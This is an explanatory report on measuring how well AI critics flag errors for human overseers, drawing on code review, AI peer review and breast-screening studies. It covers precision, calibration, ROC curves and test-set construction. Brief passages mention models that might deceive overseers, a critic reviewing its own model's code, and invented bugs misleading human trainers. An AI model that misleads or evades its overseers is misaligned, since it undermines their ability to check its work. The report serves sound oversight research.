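# Calibrating AI critics whose objections inform human oversight

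## AI critics, overseers and calibration: the basic ideas

An AI critic is an AI system that examines a piece of work, such as a code change, scientific paper, mathematical solution or medical image, and reports suspected errors to an overseer, the person who decides what to do about the work. Software companies use critics because code now arrives faster than engineers can read it. AI safety researchers are interested in them because, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) explain in *FindTheFlaws*, even experts often struggle to verify what AI systems produce, and a critic might point them to the flaws. In both settings, the overseer needs to know how much weight to give the critic's reports. That depends largely on the critic's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of cases in which it is right.

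Code review is the clearest example. When an engineer proposes a change to a program (a "pull request"), a colleague normally reads it before it is merged into the main code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a product that sends several AI agents over each pull request. The agents look for bugs, try to filter out false ones, rank the rest by severity and post comments on the change. Only a human can approve the change. In one case, an engineer changed a single line in a production service, an edit that would usually be approved quickly. The AI critic rated the problem as critical because the line would have broken authentication, the step in which a service checks who is logging in. The problem was fixed before the merge, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone.

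A comment like that one is an objection, in which the critic reports one error with its location, a reason and sometimes a stated confidence. A false alarm is an objection to something that is not an error, and an omission is a real error that the critic leaves unmentioned. The overseer's errors are separate and occur in the final decision. An overcall is a decision to act on an error that is not there, and a miss is a decision to pass work that contains a real one.

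In the login case, either the critic or the overseer could have erred without the other doing so. If the critic had posted nothing, that would have been an omission, but a careful engineer might still have spotted the fault and avoided a miss. If the engineer had dismissed the comment, there would have been a miss without an omission. If the line had been harmless, the comment would have been a false alarm, but the engineer could have avoided an overcall by trying to log in, seeing that it worked and merging the change. The link between the critic's errors and the overseer's depends on how far the overseer follows the critic. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, against other available evidence.

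The problems an AI critic misses deserve as much attention as the ones it flags. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. In the survey, 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This verification can catch false alarms but not problems the tool missed. Most respondents (82%) did say that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, but 58% said they understand the intent of such code and not every detail.

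### A thousand code changes

Suppose a team receives 1,000 code changes, and 50 of them contain one serious error each. The base rate (called prevalence in medicine) is the share of examined work that contains a real error, here 5%. The critic reports 80% of the real errors, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound changes, so its specificity, the share of sound work that it leaves unreported, is 90%.

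The critic objects to 40 of the 50 flawed changes and 95 of the 950 sound ones. The engineers therefore see 135 objections. The critic's precision is the share of these that are right, which is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. The critic leaves 865 changes without comment, and 10 of those contain an error.

Now let the code improve, so that only 10 changes in 1,000 contain an error, and leave the critic exactly as it was:

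| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct objections | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Precision | about 30% | about 7.5% |
| Omissions | 10 | 2 |
| Changes without an objection | 865 | 893 |
| Share of those with an error | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Precision has fallen by three quarters, although the critic is no worse at its job. The general formula, with sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, is

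precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

It is often easier to think in odds. An objection multiplies the odds that a change is flawed by s/f, which for this critic is 8. At a base rate of 5% the odds go from 1 to 19 up to 8 to 19, and at 1% from 1 to 99 up to 8 to 99. The same objection is evidence of the same strength in both cases, but it starts from a different place. (The calculation assumes that s and f stay put when the base rate moves. They may not, if the errors that remain in better code are also the harder ones to see.)

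The example also shows that the same critic can leave overseers with different errors. An engineer who obeys every objection and passes everything else makes 95 overcalls and 10 misses. One who ignores the critic and approves all 1,000 changes makes no overcalls and 50 misses. One who investigates all 135 objections and judges each correctly makes no overcalls and 10 misses, and can get below 10 only by also reading changes the critic didn't comment on. A better critic doesn't guarantee better decisions either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention, and the developers found more minor problems but no more of the severe ones.

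Published figures for real critics often cover only one side of this table. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. This suggests high precision, though it may overstate it because engineers may not bother to mark bad comments, and it doesn't count the problems the critic missed. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from changes with known bugs and found that the best AI reviewer named the bug within its top five comments 71.9% of the time, which measures sensitivity but not false alarms.

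Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 90 changes that AI agents had written for the web framework Django, 55 of them wrong and 35 correct. At its best setting, the model accepted 25 of the wrong changes (45%) and rejected 2 of the correct ones (6%). Among 1,000 changes with 50 errors, those rates would give about 27 correct objections and 54 false ones. This critic would object less often than the invented one, with similar precision and more than twice the omissions. The result is unfavorable to the researchers' own field, since two of them work for a company whose product runs such a reviewer before every code push. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on only 35 correct changes, and by a standard 95% interval the true rate could lie anywhere between about 2% and 19%. At a 5% base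 rate, most of the critic's objections would be correct at the low end of that range and false at the high end.

A critic's sensitivity and false-alarm rate also depend on its threshold, the level of suspicion above which it objects. Lowering the threshold produces more correct objections but also more false alarms, and each threshold fixes one pair of sensitivity and specificity. The equivalent in people is the decision criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem someone requires before rejecting work. Two engineers with different decision criteria can read the same objection, agree that it is probably wrong, and still disagree about whether to delay the release.

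### Calibration and discrimination

Besides objecting or keeping quiet, many critics can estimate the probability of an error, and that estimate can also be right or wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition of calibration: among all the predictions a system makes with a given level of confidence, the share that prove right should equal that level. If a critic puts the chance of an error at 20% for each of 100 changes, about 20 of them should contain one.

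Calibration is a property of a whole set of judgements, and a critic can have it without being useful. If critic A reports a 5% chance of a serious error for each of the 1,000 changes, and exactly 5% of them contain one, it is perfectly calibrated. But because every change gets the same estimate, the estimates don't help the engineers decide which changes to open.

Critic B reports 99% for each of the 50 flawed changes and 90% for each of the 950 sound ones. It is very poorly calibrated, since none of the changes it scores at 90% is flawed. An engineer who treated these scores as accurate probabilities would reject every change. But critic B scores every flawed change higher than every sound one, so an engineer who knew to act only on scores above 95% would make no mistakes.

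Unlike critic A, critic B has discrimination, which is the ability of a score to separate flawed work from sound work, whatever numbers it uses. The common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed change gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Critic A scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and critic B scores 1. Critic A's defect is more serious than critic B's. Somebody with past results can repair critic B by relabelling 99% as 100% and 90% as 0%, but no relabelling can help critic A, because every change would still get the same score.

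Real systems show milder versions of the same split. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators, which decide whether a text is harmful. About half of the test items were harmful. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error, with an average gap of about 13 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, but it let through 54% of the harmful items, more than any other model. Gemma-2-9B had a somewhat larger gap, about 17 points, and let through under 8%. Choosing a moderator by calibration error alone would therefore have meant choosing the one that missed the most harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B made the opposite error, flagging 85% of the harmless items. These are small models, and moderation is not code review, but the split does not depend on the subject matter.

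Calibration also depends on where the critic is used. The critic in the running example would be well calibrated if it gave each objection a confidence of 30%. On the team with 10 errors in 1,000 changes, the same 30% would be four times too high, even though the critic's discrimination would be unchanged. A calibration figure from one codebase therefore may not hold in another. Often no calibration figure is available. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent families of language models and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration.

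### Breast screening as a comparison

Experience with AI code critics goes back only a few years. Breast screening, which looks for cancer in women without symptoms, has a much longer record of experts working with second opinions, both human and mechanical. In England the National Health Service invites women from the age of 50 until they turn 71 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (NHS England, 2026) reports that screening found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25, or 9 for every 1,000 women screened. Two trained readers examine each mammogram, a practice called double reading, and each decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a further human decision settles it. Some centres arbitrate every call-back, even when both readers agree. *Assessing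 artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) found that, in data from three UK screening centres, double reading called back 4.4% of women and 18.6% of the call-backs led to a diagnosis of cancer.

Computer-aided detection software scans a mammogram and marks suspicious spots. The radiologist reads the image first, then looks at the marks, then decides. US regulators approved the software in 1998, and according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, its use on American digital screening mammograms rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Most of the marks are false. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports that commercial systems average one to two false marks per case, which for 1,000 women means 1,000 to 2,000 false marks and perhaps nine cancers. *Modern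 Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks, which seems reasonable given how many are false.

The comparison is useful mainly because cancers are rare, as serious errors in decent code are, so the low base rate has the same effect. Screening also tends to reveal later whether a patient had cancer, while software teams usually lack that kind of confirmation. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations for about two years and counted 704 cancers found by screening and 162 that surfaced between screening rounds. The overseers were 13 expert radiologists who each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year.

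In the Dutch region, a woman was called back if either reader recommended it, with no arbitration. The second reader added 612 call-backs, of which 82 turned out to be cancer, a precision of 13% compared with 21% for the first reader's call-backs. Under this rule every false alarm by a reader is an overcall, so each of the other 530 call-backs sent a healthy woman for further tests.

When an AI reader helps flag more cancers, most of the gain can be lost in arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) ran a reader study, in which several people judge the same cases with and without assistance. They took past mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, replaced the second reader with a Google AI system, and had 22 human readers arbitrate. Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged 65.4%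 of the cancers when the AI was the second reader, against 55.7% when both were human. (The totals include cancers that appeared up to three years later, so no reader could have found them all.) After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers.

A lead of almost ten points in the readers' reports shrank to about one point in the arbiters' decisions. The arbiters removed most of the false alarms, raising specificity with the AI from 88.2% to 96.8%, but they also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of these women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbiter who checked there and found nothing was not necessarily careless.

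### Where the comparison stops

A mark on a mammogram shows a location and little else. A critic built on a language model also gives reasons in fluent prose, which could help or hurt oversight. People can check a reason, as the engineer in the login case could by trying to log in. But a false reason can also persuade them. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), on the code critic CriticGPT, notes that invented bugs sometimes led human trainers to make mistakes. Decades of research on mammogram marks can show how experts divide their attention and treat prompts that are usually wrong, but not how they respond to a good argument for a false conclusion.

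In screening, the question is also the same for every image, and a biopsy can usually answer it. A code change can be wrong in several places at once and in ways that nobody listed beforehand, and engineers can disagree about whether it is wrong. In the Django experiment, an AI coder later judged that for 32 of the 55 "wrong" changes, the original request might not require the behaviour that the failing test checked, so some of the critic's apparent misses may have been correct acceptances. A critic can also reject flawed work for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues therefore score whether a model recognises that a solution is flawed separately from whether it names the flaw that human experts had identified. Warren's 36 women are a medical example of the same problem, though the error on a mammogram is at least limited to location.

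The last difference is that a code critic may be the same model that wrote the code, whereas software that reads mammograms had no part in causing the tumour. In Kerner's survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer were the same underlying model at the time. Even different models share mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If the gaps in a model's knowledge that lead it to write a bug also keep it from finding that bug as a critic, then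 a critic that finds 80% of the errors in code by human programmers may find a far smaller share in code from its own model, and testing it on human errors would not reveal the drop.

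## Building a test set of real errors and sound work

In the earlier example, we knew which 50 of the 1,000 code changes contained an error. Real work has no such answer key, so anyone who wants to measure a critic has to make one, and mistakes in the key make the measurement wrong. If the key lists a flawed change as sound, a critic's correct objection to it counts as a false alarm.

Testers can plant errors in existing work, collect errors that people found earlier, ask experts to judge each objection, or wait and see what goes wrong. Planting is the easiest way to measure sensitivity, because the tester knows where every planted error is. Expert judgement measures precision, but experts who look only at what the critic reported can't identify the errors it missed. A full test therefore needs more than one method.

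### Planting errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI systems that review scientific papers. They took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all posted online after the models' training data ended. A language model inserted 12 errors into each paper's source text, covering four types (citations, numbers, mathematics, and general problems such as a method that contradicts the results) at three levels of severity. In one abstract, for example, it changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140. The researchers put four errors in each of three copies of the paper and kept a fourth copy clean. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357.

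Three language models from different companies compared each review with the record of the planted error and voted on whether the review had found it. They were unanimous in 93.5% of cases. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions by hand, all on a single paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had given a review credit for an error that the researcher thought it had missed.

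The table gives the results for ten of the systems. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models with algebra software and a step that reads the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run programs. The short prompt is a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the long prompt contains Skepthical's full instructions. "False flags" is the share of a system's objections to the clean copies that the judges called clearly false.

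| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
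| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not tested | under 9% | not tested |

The remaining two, both small open-weight models trained for reviewing, found under 3% of the errors and had the highest shares of false flags. The prompt mattered almost as much as the model. Gemini found three times as many astrophysics errors with the long prompt as with the short one, so a result like this applies to a model together with its prompt.

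Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. A planted error is a local edit, so the rest of the paper still contradicts it. A critic can catch the planted figure of 140 galaxies by comparing the abstract with the body, without knowing any astronomy. An author who had miscounted would probably have written 140 throughout. Planting can also make a critic look worse than it is, because some of the "subtle" errors were typos that a sensible reviewer might not mention.

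The mix of errors in the test set also affects a critic's overall detection rate. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) planted 783 errors in papers from an AI conference and ran their own review system on the papers. It found 64% of the errors overall, including 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. The same system would have had a higher overall rate if a larger share of the planted errors had been correctness errors.

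Testers can make the errors less artificial. OpenAI had people insert bugs by hand when it developed CriticGPT, and FindTheFlaws, a vetted collection by Recchia and colleagues, draws on several kinds of error. Its medical set (222 items) contains mistakes that language models made on exam questions chosen because they were hard for models. Experts wrote the flawed solutions in the graduate-level science set (382 items), and a model wrote those in the mathematics set (190 items). The programming set (1,266 items) contains arguments about whether short Python programs are correct. The last set (about 4,000 sentences) covers surgery, US law and the invented language Lojban, with experts marking each solution sentence by sentence. Each set includes sound work as well as flawed work, and most flawed items come with the location or a description of the error. Recchia and colleagues warn that this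 mix may still differ from the errors of a model trying to deceive its overseer.

### Clean copies contain errors too

Zubeldia's clean copies were ordinary preprints with no planted errors, so they could still contain their authors' own mistakes. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers. The judges found only three of the flags clearly false and rated the rest as real issues or as ambiguous. A tester who assumed that the clean papers were sound would have counted all 106 as false alarms.

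This is why the researchers had every flag on a clean copy judged separately. Their "false-positive rate" is closer to one minus precision, with ambiguous flags not counted as false. It differs from the false-alarm rate in the earlier formula, which is the share of sound items that draw an objection. Skepthical averaged seven flags per clean paper, so its specificity might have been zero if each paper had been scored as a whole.

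Mathematical objections were far less reliable than general ones. Across the leading systems, the judges called 30% of the mathematical objections to astrophysics papers false, and 67% of those to machine-learning papers, against 3% of the general objections. Half of all the false objections were mathematical. The table shows that with the long prompt, GPT-5.5 made fewer false objections to the machine-learning papers (9 instead of 12), but the share of its objections that were false rose from 9.2% to 13.0%, because it also made many fewer general objections, which are rarely wrong.

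Part of the gap between mathematical and general flags may come from how they were judged. Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical flags, and algebra software can refute an equation. A panel of three language models judged the general flags, which are harder to refute when they are vague. The panel's members also agreed with each other much less on the clean copies (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58) than when they had a list of planted errors to compare against (0.90 to 0.93). No human checked their verdicts on the clean copies.

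### Asking experts about each objection

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge human and AI reviews of papers in their own subfields. The 82 papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, which had published the human reviews. The original manuscripts were also public, so the three AI reviewers could work from the version that the human reviewers had seen. Each AI could raise up to five objections per paper and had access to the supplementary files and code. The scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether a criticism was correct, then, if it was, whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

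| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer on each paper, but a larger share of their correct objections were important. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI reviewers, because the scientists who judged the objections also picked that human reviewer.

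On 27 papers, a second scientist judged the same 908 criticisms, and the two agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most of the criticisms were correct, and two people who each approved 89% of them at random would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.28. If both scientists were equally strict, then when one rejected a criticism, the other would have rejected it only a little over a third of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is better suited to lopsided data and gives 0.82. An overall precision of 86% may therefore be about right even though many of the individual "incorrect" labels are doubtful, which matters for anyone who wants to train or calibrate a critic on them.

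A fluent objection can also persuade a judge who doesn't know the field or doesn't check the work. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution had failed to correct a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, and the objection quoted the paper, but another part of the paper described a correction procedure and gave an equation for it. A judge who read only the objection and its quotations would probably have accepted it. The scientists made 37 comments about AI reviewers calling something missing when the paper contained it.

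Some arguments in FindTheFlaws reach the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning, and Recchia and colleagues found that both models and human annotators often missed the subtle faults in them. People seem to check an argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion, and an adjudicator who already suspects that the work is flawed is in that position.

### Using errors that people found earlier

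It takes less work to use errors that people have already found, such as bugs that a team later fixed or problems that earlier reviewers raised. These errors occurred naturally, so they aren't artificial like planted ones. But a list of known errors omits the ones nobody found, so a critic that finds one of those is scored as raising a false alarm.

In Kim's study, about 26% of the AI objections had no counterpart in any human review, yet the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, almost the same as for objections that humans had also raised (84.4%). If a tester used the human reviews as the answer key, 26 of every 100 AI objections would count as false alarms, though about 21 of them were right. About 12 of the other 74 were wrong but would count as correct because a human reviewer had made the same mistake.

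The list is also a poor measure of what a critic misses. Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms appeared in another human's review of the same paper. If reviewers worked independently and every problem were equally easy to spot, this would mean that one reviewer finds about a quarter of the problems. But some problems are easier to spot, which makes reviewers overlap more, so the true share is probably lower. A critic could therefore find every error on the list and still miss most of the errors in the paper.

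### Waiting for the outcome

Later events sometimes show that work contained an error, as when a bug takes down a service or a woman whose mammogram looked normal develops cancer. Such outcomes don't depend on whether an objection persuaded anyone, but they arrive late, and acting on an objection can make them impossible to observe. If an engineer rewrites a line because the critic objected to it, nobody will find out whether the original would have failed.

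The length of the wait can also change the result more than the choice of critic does. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's AI on the mammograms of 115,973 women in Britain and followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round three years later. The counts of cancers the AI flagged are calculated here from the published rates.

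| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Number the AI flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | about 800 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 84 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | about 198 | 25.1% |
| All cancers within 39 months | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54.1% |

The AI's sensitivity on the same images, with the same software and threshold, is 91% or 54%, depending on when the counting stops. The first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7% by the longer count.

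Both counts are biased. The short one includes only cancers that the human readers led doctors to find, so the AI gets no credit for finding a cancer that the readers missed. In the data that Warren and colleagues used, every cancer found at screening had been flagged by at least one of the two human readers, because that is how cancers got onto the list. The long count corrects this, but it adds cancers that nobody could have been expected to flag, including some that had not yet grown enough to see.

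In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women whose cancers had appeared between screenings. They judged that the original readers had missed 8 of the cancers (17%), that 19 (41%) were not visible, and that the other 19 had shown faint signs. The count of missed cancers may be too high, since the reviewers knew that each woman had cancer. A tester is best off reporting two counts, one of missed errors to measure what the critic should have found, and a longer one that includes errors with faint signs to measure whether it finds anything earlier than people do.

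The same problem arises in code. If a change fails six months later because another company altered its software, the failure doesn't show that the change contained an error when the critic reviewed it.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Testers also have to decide what counts as one success. They can score whether the critic objected to a flawed paper at all, whether each objection was correct, or whether each objection also gave the right location and reason. Stricter criteria give the critic a lower score. Kelly's AI flagged 25.0% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, but it marked the correct breast in 88.0% of those cases and the precise spot in 58.1%. If only precisely located cancers count, its sensitivity for these cancers falls from 25% to about 15%.

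If each item is scored as a whole, a critic can score well by objecting to everything for any reason. The critic's reason also matters to the overseer. An engineer who investigates a false reason may find nothing, dismiss the objection and merge a change that contains a different bug, or may change a correct line and leave the real error in place.

An objection that flags flawed work for the wrong reason needs its own score because, at the level of single objections, it is both a false alarm and an omission. Counting it as correct hides that the critic missed the real error, and counting it only as a false alarm hides that the work was flawed. If a critic objects to 40 of 50 flawed changes and 95 sound ones, but 10 of the 40 objections name the wrong fault, its sensitivity is 80% by whole changes and 60% by correctly identified errors. Its precision falls from 30% to 22%.

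Testers can measure this gap with FindTheFlaws. On its science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest test used the Python arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model's explanation of the fault matched the experts' in 40% of cases, and a human expert's did in 26%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the low human score suggests that experts don't always agree on what the fault is, which a better model can't fix.

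### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Experts are expensive, so testers often have a language model judge the objections and then check a sample of its verdicts against human ones. The sample makes it possible to correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

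Sensitivity and specificity here describe the judge, not the critic. If the rate in question is the share of objections that are correct, the judge's sensitivity is the share of correct objections it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect objections it rejects.

Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Suppose it judges 1,000 objections from a critic whose true precision is 30%. It accepts 270 of the 300 right objections and 210 of the 700 wrong ones, so the observed precision is 48%. The formula recovers the true figure:

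(0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.60 = 30%.

This judge overestimates the precision of any critic whose true precision is below 75% and underestimates it for any critic above that. For a critic with a true precision of 95%, it would report 87%.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the judge's error rates are estimates. If those estimates came from 100 right and 100 wrong objections labelled by humans, the 95% interval around the 30% would extend about 11 percentage points either side, however many objections the judge assessed. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so it would help to have humans label more of the wrong objections. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the rest of the labelling between right and wrong objections.

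The correction matters most when the true rate is low. Kim and colleagues used a language model to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. On a test sample, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. After correction, 3.4% of the pairs of criticisms from two human reviewers matched. With those error rates, the model's uncorrected figure would have been about 6%, and about half of the matches would have been false.

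The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new material as on the sample, and Zubeldia's hand-checked paper shows how this assumption can fail. On that paper, the panel accepted all 41 detections that the researcher accepted and 5 of the 91 that the researcher rejected, which gives a specificity of 94.5%. Correcting the astrophysics results with these rates lowers Skepthical's score from 70.6% to 69% and Gemini's score with the short prompt from 11.9% to 7%. It also puts OpenReviewer-8B, a small open-weight model that scored 1.1%, below zero. The panel evidently made fewer mistakes with reviews that found almost none of the errors, so each critic would need its own sample.

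Even with a large sample, the correction only aligns the judge with the people who labelled the sample. If those people disagree about one objection in seven, as Kim's scientists did, the correction can't show which of them is right.

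## Measuring the critic on its own

A tester runs the critic on every item in the test set and compares its output with the answer key. If the critic can only object or stay silent, this gives one pair of numbers, such as the 80% sensitivity and 10% false-alarm rate in the running example. If the critic also gives each code change a suspicion score, the tester can work out how the critic would have performed at every other threshold without running it again.

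### Sweeping the threshold

The tester starts with a threshold so high that the critic objects to nothing, lowers it step by step, and calculates the sensitivity and false-alarm rate at each step. Plotting sensitivity (vertical axis) against false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, observers rated mammograms for abnormality. The researchers counted a mammogram as abnormal if its rating was above 10, then above 20, and so on up to 90, and each cut-off gave one point on the curve.

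Every ROC curve runs from the bottom left, where the critic never objects, to the top right, where it objects to everything. If the scores are worthless, the curve is a straight diagonal, because a critic that objects to a random 30% of changes will object to 30% of both the flawed and the sound ones. Better scores move the curve towards the top left corner, where the critic would catch every error without a false alarm.

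The area under the curve is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a perfect critic. It equals the earlier measure of discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen flawed change scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. If the threshold is set at the score of one sound change, the height of the curve is the share of flawed changes that score higher. Averaging this height over all the sound changes gives the area.

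The table shows four points on a possible ROC curve for the running critic. The curve is based on the assumption, also used in signal detection theory (see below), that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. The area under the ROC curve is 0.93.

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Precision at a 5% base rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 69% | 30% |
| 5% | 68% | 42% | 12% |
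| 10% | 80% | 30% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 19% | 4% |

The area under the ROC curve includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. A team that can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of its sound changes cares about the leftmost hundredth of the plot, where a critic with a smaller total area might do better. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* points out that a ROC plot can show just the range of interest, and that readers can use it to pick a threshold if the points are labeled with their thresholds.

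Many critics built on language models give no score, so one way to get extra points for a curve is to change the prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a study of when models refuse harmful requests, drew its curves this way, with one point for each model and type of prompt. But a new prompt can change more than the threshold. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) built 48 pairs of backtests, which are trials of a trading strategy on past prices. The backtests in each pair differed only by one methodological error, such as using prices from the future.

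When the researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to audit the code without a list of possible errors, it found 73% of the errors and raised false alarms on 94% of the sound versions. With a list of eight error types, it found 100% of the errors and raised false alarms on 21% of the sound versions. When the researchers also told it that sound backtests were common, it still found every error and raised no false alarms. Sensitivity rose while false alarms fell, so these prompts did more than move the model along one ROC curve.

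### Precision when errors are rare

A ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, because one axis covers only flawed work and the other only sound work. This makes it easy to compare results from different test sets, but it hides how many false alarms the overseer will see. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can be deceptive when one class greatly outnumbers the other, because readers misinterpret specificity. The table's false-alarm rates of 1% and 10% are less than a tenth of the plot's width apart, but for the team with a 1% base rate, precision is 30% at the first and 7.5% at the second.

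A precision-sensitivity curve plots precision against sensitivity at each threshold. A critic that objects at random has a precision equal to the base rate, so the baseline is a flat line at that rate, such as 5% or 1%.

But each curve is valid for only one base rate of errors, and test sets usually contain far more errors than real work does. In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, where 55 of the 90 changes were wrong, Claude Opus 5.5 had a precision of 94% at its best setting. If only 5% of the changes had been wrong, its precision would have been about 33%. A tester should therefore recalculate precision for the expected base rate before drawing the curve.

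### Several objections to one item

An ordinary ROC curve needs one score per item, but a critic may raise five objections to one code change, some right and some wrong. One solution is to keep only the highest score for each item, as *Low tube voltage CT for improved detection of pancreatic cancer* did with radiologists' marks on scans. This ignores whether the critic found the error or something else. Suppose a critic reviews four changes:

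| Change | Real errors | Critic's objections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | One of the errors (90%), a harmless line (70%) |
| 2 | 1 | A harmless line (80%) |
| 3 | 0 | Two harmless lines (60% and 40%) |
| 4 | 0 | None |

This critic found only one of the three errors and raised four false objections. Its area under the ROC curve is still 1 when we rank changes by their highest score, because the flawed changes get 90% and 80% and the sound ones get 60% and nothing.

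Free-response ROC analysis, which radiology researchers use for this problem, scores each mark separately. *Extracolonic Findings* defines the vertical axis as the share of errors that the reader located and the horizontal axis as the average number of false marks per item, which has no upper limit. At its lowest threshold, the critic in the example locates 33% of the errors and makes an average of one false mark per change.

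The area under this curve is hard to interpret because the horizontal axis has no upper limit. An alternative curve replaces the number of false marks with the share of items that have at least one, using the highest-rated false mark on each. *Computer-aided detection of brain metastasis on 3D MR imaging* describes the resulting summary number as the chance that a real lesion, marked or not, gets a higher rating than a false mark.

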